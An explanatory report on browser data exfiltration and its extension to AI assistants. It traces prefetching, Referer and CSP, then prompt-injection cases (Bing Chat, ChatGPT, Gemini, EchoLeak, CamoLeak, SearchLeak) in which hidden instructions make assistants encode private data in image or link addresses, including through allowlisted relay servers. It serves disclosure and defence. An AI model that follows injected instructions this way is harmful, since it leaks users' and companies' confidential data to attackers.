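A chat app makes a preview because somebody has put a link in a message. To save time, a browser may contact a website with less reason, such as when the user has typed two letters in the address bar or rested the pointer on a link for a fifth of a second. Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld write in *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (2016) that looking up a server's IP address can take from 200 milliseconds to a few seconds, and that large web companies have found that a half-second delay can reduce a site's traffic by 20%.

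### What leaves the computer early

Browsers have four ways of getting a head start. Each does everything that the one above it does, and adds a step.

| Technique | What the browser does early | Who can notice | Are the path and query string sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early name lookup (DNS prefetching) | Asks for the IP address that belongs to a domain | The user's name service and the domain's own name server | No |
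| Early connection (preconnecting) | Opens a connection to the server | The site, which gets the user's IP address | No |
| Prefetching a page | Requests the page and keeps the reply | The site | Yes |
| Prerendering | Loads the page's images and runs its code in a hidden tab | The site, and other sites that supply parts of the page | Yes |

A name lookup can leak information even if the browser never requests a page. The browser uses the lookup only to find a server's address, and sends it through the user's name service. Whoever runs the domain's name server therefore doesn't see who looked up the name, but does learn that somebody did, and roughly where the lookup came from. The name is text, so it can also carry a little data.

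Chrome makes some early requests based on its own predictions. According to Chrome for Developers' guide *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022, last updated January 2026), Chrome connects to a site when it is more than 30% confident that the user is typing that address, and prerenders the page when it is more than 50% confident. In the guide's example, Chrome was moderately confident that the user wanted Google Sheets after the letter "s", and confident enough to prerender it after "sh". Chrome may also prerender a bookmarked page when the pointer rests on the bookmark, or a search results page when the search engine requests it.

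The address-bar predictions draw on the user's own browsing history, so a stranger has little influence over them. Links on a web page are different because somebody else wrote them. Google found in 2005 that a lot can go wrong when software follows such links by itself.

### Google Web Accelerator

Google Web Accelerator sped up browsing, partly by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked. It raised privacy objections as soon as it came out in May 2005. Haacked's blog post *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) quoted the program's privacy policy, under which Google's servers received and logged the user's page requests, except encrypted ones. The author decided against installing it.

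Worse problems appeared within days because many web applications used ordinary links for actions such as deleting a document, and Web Accelerator followed these links too. Gruber (2005) quoted Jason Fried, whose company 37signals made Basecamp and Backpack, as writing that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page". Some applications showed the prompt "Are you sure you want to delete this?" before deleting anything, but the prompt depended on JavaScript that Web Accelerator ignored.

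Search engines had followed links for years without deleting the contents of people's accounts, because their robots couldn't log in. Web Accelerator worked alongside users who had already logged in. Willison (2005) noted in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that people had seen it preload links inside password-protected applications.

Some web developers argued that the applications were badly built and Web Accelerator had merely exposed the problem. By convention, a GET request, the kind that a link produces, should only retrieve something, and a site should use another kind of request to change or delete data. Bicking replied in *Breaking the Web We Have* that some people paid too much attention to the HTTP standard and not enough to how the web actually worked. He pointed out that Mozilla's browser also prefetched pages, but only if a site had opted in.

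37signals blocked the program. According to eWeek, a few of its users had complained of deleted accounts. Google, which was also dealing with problems on forum sites, planned to work on a fix in the program and to tell the owners of affected sites how to correct their caching settings. It later discontinued Web Accelerator.

Browsers leave most decisions about prefetching links to the website, but developers still have to watch for links that trigger an action when fetched. MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a reference page for developers, warns against prefetching addresses that sign the user out, put an item in a shopping cart, send a login code by text message or use up one of a reader's free articles for the month.

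### When Chrome may fetch a page early

A website can now give Chrome speculation rules that specify which links to prefetch or prerender and how eagerly. At the most eager setting, Chrome starts as soon as it reads the rules. At the others, it waits until the pointer has rested on a link for 10 or 200 milliseconds, or until the user presses the mouse button. On phones, which have no pointer, one setting makes Chrome start 50 milliseconds after a link scrolls into view.

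Chrome also sets limits of its own:

- At the most eager setting, it prefetches at most 50 pages and prerenders at most 10. At the other settings, the limit is two of each, and a new one replaces the oldest.
- It prerenders only pages from the same origin, which roughly means the same web address up to the first slash. Another part of the same site can agree to prerendering by sending a header, but an unrelated site cannot.
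- It prefetches a page from an unrelated site only if the user has no cookies from that site. Otherwise, as MDN explains, sites could use the cookies to track people through pages they might never visit.
- It makes no such early requests if the user has turned off "Preload pages" or is saving data, if memory is short, or if the battery is low and the energy saver is on.

Edge supports speculation rules as well. Firefox does not, and Safari has them only as an experimental feature that users must switch on.

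The browser labels each early request with a header, so that the site can postpone an action until the user opens the page, or refuse the request by returning an error. This would have prevented many of the problems 37signals had. The header doesn't prevent exfiltration, because it relies on the site's owner to act on it, and the owner may be the attacker.

### Hiding the person who prefetches

An early request normally reveals the user's IP address to the site, even if the user never opens the page. *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome*, by Hempenius, Baheux and Buettner, describes how Google tried to avoid this for people who follow links from Google Search and other participating websites. Google began introducing the system with Chrome 103 on Android.

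Chrome makes an encrypted connection to the linked site through a proxy. The proxy can read the site's domain, but not the full address or the page. The site receives the request from the proxy's IP address, which corresponds to the user's country. Chrome sends no cookies and only limited information about itself. If the user has a cookie for the page, Chrome still makes the request without it, but doesn't use the reply. Presumably this is so that a missing request doesn't reveal to the site that the user has been there before.

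A website can refuse these requests, or accept only a share of them, by publishing a small file that the proxy reads. Hempenius and colleagues expected most site owners to have little reason to do either. In earlier tests, the system increased page requests by less than 2%, and the main content of prefetched pages appeared 20% to 30% faster.

The company that runs the proxy can't read the address, as with the proxy Signal introduced for link previews. Like Gmail's image proxy, the design hides the user's device but passes on any data in the address. Other browser makers have been slow to copy it. The *Minutes* (2025) of a session at a web standards conference record only one implementation of such a proxy, and a specification that left most details open.

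### The address of the previous page

When a browser opens a link or loads an image, it usually adds a header called Referer (a misspelling of "referrer") with the address of the page the user is on. Suppose a health website puts a visitor's search for "HIV test" in the query string of its results page, and the page contains an advertiser's image. If the header contained the full address, the advertiser would learn what the visitor had searched for, even though the health site never meant to share it.

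Browsers used to send the full address of the page making a request by default, unless the request went from an encrypted page to an unencrypted one. Each browser began to change this separately. According to text/plain's *Improving Privacy by Limiting Referrers* (2019), in October 2019 Firefox shortened the address in private windows and in requests to known trackers, Safari's tracking protection shortened it in requests to any other site, and Brave sent a false address.

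Van Cleve (2020), in *Intent to Ship*, then announced a stricter default for Chrome, called strict-origin-when-cross-origin. The browser sends the full address only to the same origin. Other sites receive just the scheme and domain, such as https://example.com, and an unencrypted site receives nothing from an encrypted page. Can I use's *HTTP header*, a table of browser features, lists the default from Chrome and Edge 85, Firefox 87 and Safari 15. Mozilla said in its announcement, which a user reposted on the forum NamePros, that the change was meant to prevent accidental leaks.

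The change is one of the more successful in this area because it protects users even when neither they nor the site's owner has heard of the problem. A site can still choose to send full addresses, as Nalpas notes in *A new default Referrer-Policy for Chrome*. And the browser can shorten only the address of the page the user came from, not the address it is requesting.

### Content Security Policy

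A website can control the requests themselves with a Content Security Policy (CSP), which it sends with the page. The browser blocks anything the policy does not permit. A policy consists of rules for different types of content, such as img-src for images, script-src for scripts, and connect-src for connections that scripts open. A default-src rule covers most types that have no rule of their own.

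Van Acker and colleagues give this example:

`default-src 'self'; img-src http://example.com`

Under this policy, the browser loads images only from example.com and everything else only from the site that sent the page. If someone adds an image from another server to the page, the browser doesn't request it. Some makers of AI assistants use CSP for the same purpose.

Security experts have long disagreed about whether CSP should prevent leaks. The Mozilla researchers who proposed it promised that a visitor's information would go only to the site and to hosts the site had authorised. The specification was much vaguer. In a discussion among its developers, one participant wrote that they would never close all the routes for exfiltration and that it was "not even worth trying". Mike West, who edited the specification, did not want to give up entirely. Van Acker and his colleagues considered the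 vagueness dangerous because other researchers had already built security tools that relied on CSP to stop data from leaving.

Researchers used early requests to show that a Content Security Policy (CSP) could not be trusted to stop data leaks. They set up test pages with a policy that prohibited all outside content, opened them in twelve desktop and mobile browsers, and watched their own name server and web server for requests. All twelve browsers leaked in at least some of the tests, including the nine that supported CSP. CSP did not cover name lookups, and browsers often failed to apply it to prefetching. Of the nine, Safari leaked only name lookups, while the others also sent complete requests, including the path and query string.

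How much could leak depended on what the attacker could add to the page. An attacker who could add only a link learned when a visitor opened the page and the visitor's rough location, and only in some browsers. A link written in advance, like a tracking pixel, could contain only what the attacker already knew, but a script could send out cookies or the text of the whole page.

The researchers also visited 879,407 pages on popular websites and found that few had a policy that would stop even an ordinary leak. Of the 31,364 CSPs they found on these pages, only 1,322, or about 4%, blocked requests to an attacker's domain. Most of the rest were probably written for other purposes, such as controlling which scripts could run. Site owners could ask browsers not to look up names automatically, but of the browsers that had the feature, only Firefox also refused lookups that the page explicitly requested.

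Van Acker and colleagues mention another weakness of strict policies, identified in earlier research. Because these policies filter requests by destination, they can't stop data from going to a permitted site where the attacker can collect it. Many policies permit analytics services, for example, and anyone can open an account with one.

### Connection Allowlists

Google has since added a separate feature to Chrome to close the gaps around early requests. In the draft specification *Connection Allowlists*, West says that CSP's coverage is incomplete, citing early name lookups and WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and other direct connections. West also argues that separate rules for images, scripts and fonts make little sense for preventing leaks, since a leak through a font request does as much harm as one through an image.

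With Chrome's new Connection Allowlists feature, a site sends the browser a list of allowed addresses. Before making any covered connection for the page, Chrome checks the destination against the list and blocks the connection if nothing matches. For a name lookup, it can check only the domain. According to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), the list also applies when the page sends the user to another address, which CSP did not restrict. The announcement gives AI-generated code as one reason for the feature. A website that lets people run such code could use an allowlist to keep it from sending data to unlisted addresses.

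Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 152* (2026) dates the feature's general release to 25 August 2026. Google was still extending it during its trial. In March, Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) reported that it covered name lookups, early connections and prefetching requested by a page, but not yet WebRTC or connections that Chrome opens based on its own predictions. Neither Mozilla nor Apple had said whether it would adopt the feature.

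The draft also acknowledges that an allowlist applies to only one page or background script, so an attacker who can run code there may be able to send the data from a less restricted page on the same site. The first version also blocked every redirect, which West doubted would work for real websites. Still, the feature is the most direct answer so far to the 2016 findings, at least for sites that use it and visitors who have Chrome.

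### Text that leaks a page without running code

Enthusiasm for Content Security Policy (CSP) was growing in 2011 because it promised to stop attackers from running scripts on other people's websites. Zalewski (2011), in *post-XSS landscape*, told a security mailing list about an essay on what attackers could do without scripts. They could still do a great deal, and some attacks required the victim only to open the page.

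Websites often display text from strangers, such as comments and product reviews. HTML uses certain characters for markup, especially "<", so a site must convert them in this text for the browser to show them as ordinary characters. If it doesn't, a comment can add an image to the page. An attacker can leave the image's markup incomplete, and the browser may then read the next part of the page as the rest of the image's address. When the browser requests the image, it sends that part of the page to the attacker's server.

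The page might contain private messages, a contact list or a record of purchases. It might also contain a private link that opens a document, or a hidden code the site uses to check that a request comes from its own pages. The method works only if the secret comes after the attacker's text. Zalewski estimated the chance of this at 50% if the order were random, and often higher in practice, because many pages contain several copies of the same secret.

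A CSP that restricts images blocks this request, but Zalewski listed other kinds of markup that could carry the same data. He considered attempts to prevent exfiltration "very unlikely to be successful". Data could leave by indirect routes, such as the Referer header, which browsers later shortened. It might not even have to leave the site. In one of his examples, a shop's customer unknowingly publishes their home address as a product review, where the attacker can read it. This is a strong reason not to rely on any one barrier, but a weaker reason to go without them, since each makes some attacks fail.

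Chrome restricted the image method in 2017. West (2017), in *Intent to Remove*, proposed blocking any web request whose address had originally contained both a line break and a "<". Hardly anyone writes such an address on purpose, so the combination suggests that part of a page has ended up in it. West estimated that this would affect about 0.01% of page views. In a sample of 100,000 websites, he found 25 affected pages. Of these, 20 were already broken in some way, and five contained advertising or tracking scripts that would stop working. The restriction was in the test version of Chrome 61 that August. Chrome still allowed addresses with only a line break because too many sites used them.

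Other browser makers were less keen. Christensen (2017), an Apple engineer, replied to the proposal in *Consider blocking requests to HTTP(S) URLs* and was "very opposed to this approach". West had also filed the request with Mozilla, under the username mkwst, and it was still open eight years later.

Zalewski's image attack is the nearest web precedent for leaks from AI assistants. The website was only supposed to display a stranger's text, but the browser sent out private data while displaying it. However, the attacker needed a site with a programming mistake and a page with the secret in the right place. The stolen text also still contained bits of markup, which is why Chrome could recognise it. An agent following hidden instructions can write a complete, correctly formed address that a rule like Chrome's would not catch.

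## How can an image in an AI assistant's reply carry private data out?

An AI assistant can make a user's browser contact a server even if the assistant has no tool for browsing the web. Most assistants write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images, in which a short piece of text containing a web address stands for an image. The chat interface converts the reply into part of a web page. If someone asks for a picture of a tree and the model writes the address of one, the user's browser loads the picture and shows it in the chat. The server hosting the picture receives the whole address, including anything else the model has put in it.

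### From a comment on a web page to a server log

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the full attack in 2023 on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, and described the test in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser and answer questions about it. Rehberger put instructions on a test page. A stranger could do the same on a real site by leaving a comment or buying an advertisement.

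When the user started a chat, Bing Chat read the page and followed the instructions. It waited a couple of turns, then added an image reference to its reply. The image's address pointed to Rehberger's server and contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, plus a secret from further down the page. The interface turned the reference into an image, so the browser requested the address and sent the data to the server. The attack worked without a click from the user and, unlike Zalewski's image attack, without a programming mistake in the page.

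Hidden instructions can also arrive in data from an assistant's tools, and could arrive in images, audio and video as models begin to accept those formats (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says indirect prompt injection is among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives, and data theft is among the most widely reported results.

### Why safeguards in the model do not control the browser

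Once the model has written the reply, the interface converts it and the browser loads whatever images it contains. The browser handles an image from a hijacked assistant like any other image. A safeguard inside the model can make the model less likely to write the address, but has no effect once the model has written it.

Microsoft uses several safeguards of this kind. Its developers write standing instructions on how the model should treat outside text. A technique called Spotlighting marks this text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's request. A separate program, Prompt Shields, checks incoming text for known kinds of attack. Microsoft calls all of these defences probabilistic because they stop many attacks but may miss some. Defence is difficult partly because the possible attacks are so varied. More than 800 people took part in a public contest Microsoft held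 to test such defences, and the published collection of their attempts contains over 370,000 prompts.

A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. An interface that never loads images from unknown servers is one example, because hidden instructions cannot change the interface's code, however they are worded. Microsoft says that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically, so it designs its products assuming that some will succeed and tries to prevent the harm they could cause. It compares this approach to the protections that keep memory errors in ordinary software from being exploited.

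The guarantee covers only the route that the defence blocks. Microsoft lists three other ways for data to leak: a link that the user clicks, a tool that can write to a public place, and a covert signal, such as whether the assistant uses a certain tool. An assistant that cannot load images may still follow an attacker's instructions and give its user a false answer.

### The cases of 2023 and 2024

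These cases are history, and all the products have changed since.

In April 2023, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko published *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, a report highlighted by Willison (2023). In the attack, a website secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it, ChatGPT could add a transparent, one-pixel image to its reply and to every later reply in the same chat. Each image's address carried something from the conversation to the attacker, such as the user's latest question or a piece of code that ChatGPT had just corrected.

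Samoilenko reported that the same instructions sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied. Success also depended on the earlier conversation and on how the user phrased the next question. Recent questions and code were easy to obtain, but passwords and access keys were very difficult. He accepted that users should check what they paste, but he thought OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT reply with images in Markdown at all.

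Rehberger reported the flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. His old tests no longer worked. He found that Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy that allowed images from only four Microsoft domains, which still let it display the pictures it generated for users.

OpenAI received Rehberger's report a day after Microsoft, and its decision was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* records that Anthropic closed the same route in its assistant, Claude, while ChatGPT was still vulnerable. Google fixed it in a studio for developers after a report in August 2023. It rated the impact as high but the likelihood as low. Rehberger thought this sensible because hostile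 text could reach that product only if somebody pasted it in or used it to customise the model (Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*).

Writer.com, which sells a writing assistant to companies, rejected a report that the assistant could leak data, but later fixed the problem. According to PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Writer.com via indirect prompt injection*, Writer replied on 5 December 2023 that it did not consider the behaviour a security issue, because real customer accounts had no access to websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same problem and published its findings ten days later. On 19 December it learned that images and links could no longer leak data this way.

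OpenAI also acted that December. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how ChatGPT's web version began to ask an OpenAI server about each image address before displaying the image. If the server judged the address unsafe, the browser never requested it. Rehberger had shown the leak to an audience only a day earlier, with a volunteer as the victim, and he welcomed the change. But the check was imperfect:

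- It sometimes approved images from unknown sites, so small amounts of data could still get out.
- OpenAI did not explain how it judged an address. The server approved one image on Rehberger's site and refused another with an almost identical address.
- The request for a judgement came from the web page, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own version of the check. The iPhone app did not have one yet.

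Rehberger advised OpenAI to limit the number of images per reply and to run the check on its servers, so that it would protect every app at once. Willison (2023) called the fix "a bit weird" and contrasted it with the simpler option of blocking all external images.

The next well-known case was GitHub Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for programmers. It could read a programmer's private code together with code from strangers, which might contain hidden instructions. Rehberger reported on 25 February 2024 that the assistant could leak data through images. GitHub replied in March that it already knew of the bug, and confirmed a fix on 12 June, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

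Rehberger thought the fix had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any Markdown images, but Willison wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub had disabled only images from untrusted domains. A summary in Vulners' *GitHub* supports Willison's account and adds that GitHub introduced a warning before links. Rehberger may have tested only images from untrusted domains.

Willison saw in all these cases the combination he later called the lethal trifecta, with the data leaving through Markdown images. His list of earlier examples already included Google Bard, Google NotebookLM and Amazon Q. His article *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (October 2024) added Mistral's Le Chat, which restricted images after researchers reported a leak.

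### Blocking, listing or checking

Vendors have restricted images in three main ways.

| Response | Examples | Which images still appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external images | Gemini | At most those that the product itself supplies | Links and tools can still leak data |
| Only images from listed sites | Bing Chat in 2023, GitHub Copilot Chat in 2024 | Those from sites that the vendor trusts | Data may leave through a trusted site |
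| A check on each image address | ChatGPT since December 2023 | Those from any site, if the address passes | The check may approve a harmful address, and some apps may lack it |

The first is the easiest to get right, because the interface never has to decide whether an address is safe. Users lose little in most conversations, but they would lose more in an assistant used to find products or places, where they expect photographs from other companies' websites.

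A vendor can still allow some images by loading them only from a list of approved sites. If the vendor enforces the list with a Content Security Policy, outsiders can inspect it, as Rehberger did with Bing Chat. This defense works only if none of the listed sites can pass data to an attacker. Van Acker and colleagues had already warned about this weakness in ordinary websites, and attacks on Microsoft's assistants, such as EchoLeak, later exploited it.

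Checking each address allows the widest choice of images. It also gives the vendor a record of suspicious addresses, which could help it notice an attack. But the vendor has to find a rule that separates harmful addresses from harmless ones, and if it keeps the rule secret, outsiders can't judge how well it works.

### ChatGPT, Copilot and GitHub Copilot Chat in 2026

OpenAI has made its check stricter. Rehberger showed ways around the first version at a security conference in late 2024, and found that OpenAI had left it out of the iPhone and Mac apps. Further changes around August 2025 stopped those attacks. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026) explains the current rule. ChatGPT may open addresses that OpenAI's crawler has collected from the public web or that the user has typed into the chat. It treats an address that the model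 has just composed as unsafe.

Rehberger calls the change a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information can still get out, and a developer at OpenAI might build a new feature without knowing that it needs the check. He suggests that ChatGPT also avoid requesting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would make the remaining leaks harder to use.

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT still loaded some images from strangers' servers. The security company Permiso added instructions to the end of a web page, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. According to the company's *ChatGPhish*, ChatGPT wrote a normal summary and then added an image from a server the testers controlled. Whenever the reply appeared, the server received the user's IP address, browser name, the exact time and, in some cases, the address of the previous page.

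The request contained none of the user's conversation. The testers had written the image's address in advance, so, as with a tracking pixel in an email, they learned only that somebody had asked ChatGPT about their page. The test therefore doesn't contradict Rehberger's account of the check, which is mainly meant to stop addresses that contain private data. Permiso was at least as concerned about fraud. Its hidden instructions could make ChatGPT display a false security alert with a link, or a QR code that led to a site the attacker chose.

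OpenAI could not reproduce the behaviour that Permiso first reported on 29 April. It classed a more detailed report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, so someone else had probably already reported the behaviour. Permiso published its findings on 29 May and did not mention a fix.

Microsoft has renamed Bing Chat as Copilot. Its 2025 account of its defences describes a deterministic block on image leaks, which the company introduced after one of Rehberger's reports, and similar steps against some untrusted links. Microsoft also says it looks for variants of each reported problem.

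Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images altogether after a researcher found another leak in June 2025, this time through GitHub's own infrastructure. This went further than GitHub's 2024 fix. The report concerned the assistant built into GitHub, and it is less clear whether the change also applies to Copilot Chat in code editors.

### Google's Markdown sanitizer

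Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company blocks external images in its assistant, Gemini. A program called a Markdown sanitizer finds the addresses of external images in Gemini's reply and does not display those images. This applies to the Gemini app and to Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software. Google concludes that the image leak in EchoLeak is "not applicable to Gemini".

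Google treats links differently. It checks them against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and removes those that look suspicious. In Google's example, Gemini summarises an email thread that contains an unsafe link, and the summary shows "suspicious link removed" in place of the link.

The sanitizer is one of several defenses. Before Gemini replies, other programs look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and extra text reminds the model to stay on the user's task. Gemini also asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies users when it has stopped an attack.

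Outside researchers have confirmed part of this account. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Gemini filtered or restricted images and links, sent links through a Google address, and cut off some suspicious replies. Because these routes were well guarded, Tenable looked for a leak through Gemini's tools and found one in the browsing tool. The sanitizer seems to have worked, but it did not cover the request Gemini made through that tool.

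It did not cover every product with the Gemini name either. SC Media describes GeminiJack, a zero-click leak that the security company Noma Labs discovered in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's data. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee later made a relevant search, Gemini could place the results in the address of an external image. The flaw, which Google has since addressed, was nearly the same as the one in Bing Chat. This suggests that even a company with a good defence may fail to apply it everywhere.

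Google still relies on rules of this kind. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists cleaning web addresses among the company's deterministic defences. Google manages these defences from one central system and can change their settings faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

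Google has openly left one-click leaks unfixed, in which data gets out when the user clicks a link. In October 2025, the software security company Checkmarx reported that Gemini could write an ordinary link with private data in its address. Safe Browsing removes only links that Google already has reason to distrust, so a link to a new domain might pass. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* calls this an acceptable answer, but argues that Google should warn users because it leaves them to manage the risk.

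### Is it a flaw if the user took a risk?

Checkmarx disagreed more strongly with Microsoft, over a leak that required no click. In Checkmarx's demonstration, Copilot Chat in a programmer's working environment read an online source containing hostile instructions, then wrote an image reference whose address included a secret key for Anthropic's Claude. Checkmarx had already cancelled the key. No picture appeared in the chat, but the request still reached the testers' server.

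Microsoft received the report on 15 October 2025, said on 28 October that its engineers were still working on it, and closed it on 4 November without a fix. In its reply, which Checkmarx published in full, Microsoft said it did not class the behaviour as a vulnerability because the demonstration required "multiple non-default user actions" and did not work reliably in different environments, and because the product displayed warnings. It also referred to "Workplace Trust", by which it probably meant Workspace Trust, a feature of its code editor that asks users whether they trust the code in a folder. The feature relies on people reviewing the code they choose to run. Microsoft called the report thoughtful and passed it to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

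Checkmarx complains that agent makers generally treat such behaviour as a risk the user has accepted. It considers the attack simple to set up, because the attacker needs only an online source that the agent relies on, such as an article, but it concedes that getting the agent to read that source can be complicated. It recommends that vendors remove or block images in replies, and that web-based agents also use a strict Content Security Policy, a measure it accuses Microsoft of ignoring.

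The result of the attack is serious by Microsoft's own definitions. In a 2025 article, Microsoft says that a prompt injection becomes a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration. In its severity classification for AI systems, it gives the highest rating, "Critical", to an injection that lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user. Microsoft did not deny that the key had left the computer, but the classification also considers how easy an attack is, and the two companies differ on that.

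The argument about trust is persuasive when the hostile text is in a code folder that the programmer has agreed to trust. It is weaker for a web article, which the programmer may never have seen. The argument about unusual settings is harder to assess because Microsoft did not say in its reply which actions it meant. If a programmer had to dismiss several clear warnings first, it would be hard to call the attack "zero-click". Checkmarx does not explain how the request got past the restriction on images that GitHub had announced for Copilot Chat in 2024.

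Companies sometimes reverse a refusal like Microsoft's, as OpenAI and Writer.com did in 2023. In this case, Checkmarx's timeline still listed no fix in July 2026. The following month, Microsoft fixed a different flaw in Copilot Chat for its code editor. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes how hostile content could make the assistant write files outside the folder the user had opened, but only if the user had chosen a mode that approves edits automatically. Microsoft rated that flaw "Important", so it does not reject every report that depends on the user having chosen a risky setting.

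## Why did lists of trusted sites fail to stop leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search whatever the employee using it is allowed to open. This usually includes a mailbox, a calendar and the files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Copilot's web page has a Content Security Policy (CSP) that lets the browser load images only from sites on Microsoft's allowlist. Even so, between June 2025 and December 2026 security researchers published three sets of flaws that could leak company data from Copilot: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Another report, CamoLeak, described a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, the programming assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

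In most of these cases, the browser contacted only a service on the list, and that service passed the data on to the attacker. Microsoft and GitHub have since fixed every flaw in the table.

| | EchoLeak | CamoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak (images) | ReLeak (Office files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Aim Labs | Legit Security | Varonis Threat Labs | Cato AI Labs | Cato AI Labs |
| What could leave | Anything Copilot had retrieved for its answer | Private code and access keys | Emails, calendar entries, indexed files | Company data open to the user | Company data open to the user |
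| Service that passed the request on | A Microsoft Teams proxy | Camo, GitHub's image proxy | Bing | Bing | Microsoft's background processing of stored files |
| Clicks needed | None | None | One | None | None |
| Reported | Early 2025 | June 2025 | Before the June 2026 fix | July to August 2026 | July to August 2026 |
| Fixed | By June 2025 | August 2025 | Early June 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
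| Known exploitation | None | None reported | None | None | None |

### How an approved service becomes a relay

Suppose a company lets its assistant's page load images only from the company's own search engine. The search engine can also find pictures similar to one whose address the user supplies, and to do this its server downloads that picture and analyses it.

An agent following hidden instructions can write an image address that uses this feature. The address begins with the search engine's domain, but it also contains the address of a second picture, which is on the attacker's server and has private data in its path. Two requests follow:

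1. The browser asks the search engine for the image. The search engine is on the allowlist, so the CSP permits the request.
2. The search engine's server asks the attacker's server for the second picture, and the private data arrives in the attacker's log.

The CSP has no effect on the second request, because it restricts only the user's browser and another machine makes that request. Dolev Taler, the Varonis researcher who found SearchLeak, warns that any approved domain is a "potential exfiltration channel" if its servers fetch addresses that users supply (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). If one site on a list of ten will fetch any address it receives, the list effectively allows the whole public web.

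Security specialists call the underlying weakness server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request the attacker chooses. Taler points out that it is more than a decade old. Attackers have typically used it to reach private machines on the server's own network. In the Copilot cases, they would instead have used it to send data out to the public internet.

A relay is more convenient for an attacker than the permitted analytics services that Van Acker and colleagues warned about, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the approved service and can receive the data on any server.

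Image proxies like Gmail's are obvious candidates for relays because their purpose is to fetch images from other sites. An allowlisted proxy hides the attacker's domain from the check because the browser connects only to the proxy.

Relays also make leaks harder to notice, because the employer's network may record only a connection to Bing, which is unlikely to look suspicious. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that neither a filter that checks a domain's reputation nor a CSP that trusts Bing accounts for an AI system that treats part of an address as instructions.

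### Two image proxies, in Teams and GitHub

In EchoLeak, the attacker sent an employee one email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieved it later when the employee asked an ordinary work question. Copilot then wrote an image reference containing private data, and the browser loaded the image through a proxy belonging to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. Microsoft's CSP allowed that proxy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, any data in Copilot's context (the text supplied to the model for its answer) could leak this way.

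Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and promptly reported it. Microsoft took nearly five months to fix it. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a fix was apparently ready in April, but that Microsoft's engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said the delay was on the "very high side".

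Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability depends on what counts as zero-click, since Rehberger's 2023 image leak in Bing Chat needed no click either. EchoLeak was more dangerous in that the attacker needed only the victim's email address and did not have to wait for the victim to visit anything.

The most detailed academic study of the case is *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral (2025), who had no part in the discovery. It examines why Microsoft's defences failed and recommends separating trusted from untrusted text in what the model receives. It also recommends making the model's access to data depend on where the text it is acting on came from, so that an email from a stranger could not lead the model to open confidential files. Its other recommendations are better filters and a strict CSP. But Copilot already had a CSP, and a stricter one would have helped only if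 it had excluded the Teams proxy.

GitHub similarly uses a proxy, Camo, to load the pictures from across the web that programmers put in their documentation and comments. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that instructions hidden in a proposed code change could take over Copilot Chat when somebody else asked it about the change. The assistant worked with that person's permissions, so it could send private code and access keys out through Camo.

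Camo fetches images only from addresses that GitHub has prepared and signed in advance, and an agent cannot produce a valid signature by itself. Mayraz showed that data could still get out. Restricting which addresses a relay accepts is worth doing, but it is risky to assume that this makes the relay safe.

Programmers lose little from GitHub's decision to stop displaying images in Copilot Chat, since they mostly want text and code from the assistant. GitHub also no longer has to find every service on its list of trusted sites that might forward a request.

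### Bing, in June and again in November

Bing's search-by-image feature, which is much like the one in the example above, served as the relay in two separate reports. Microsoft's list for the Copilot page allowed images from every address under bing.com. That entry covers every feature Bing has now or adds later, including any that Microsoft didn't consider when writing the list. A CSP can instead name a single server, or even a single folder on it.

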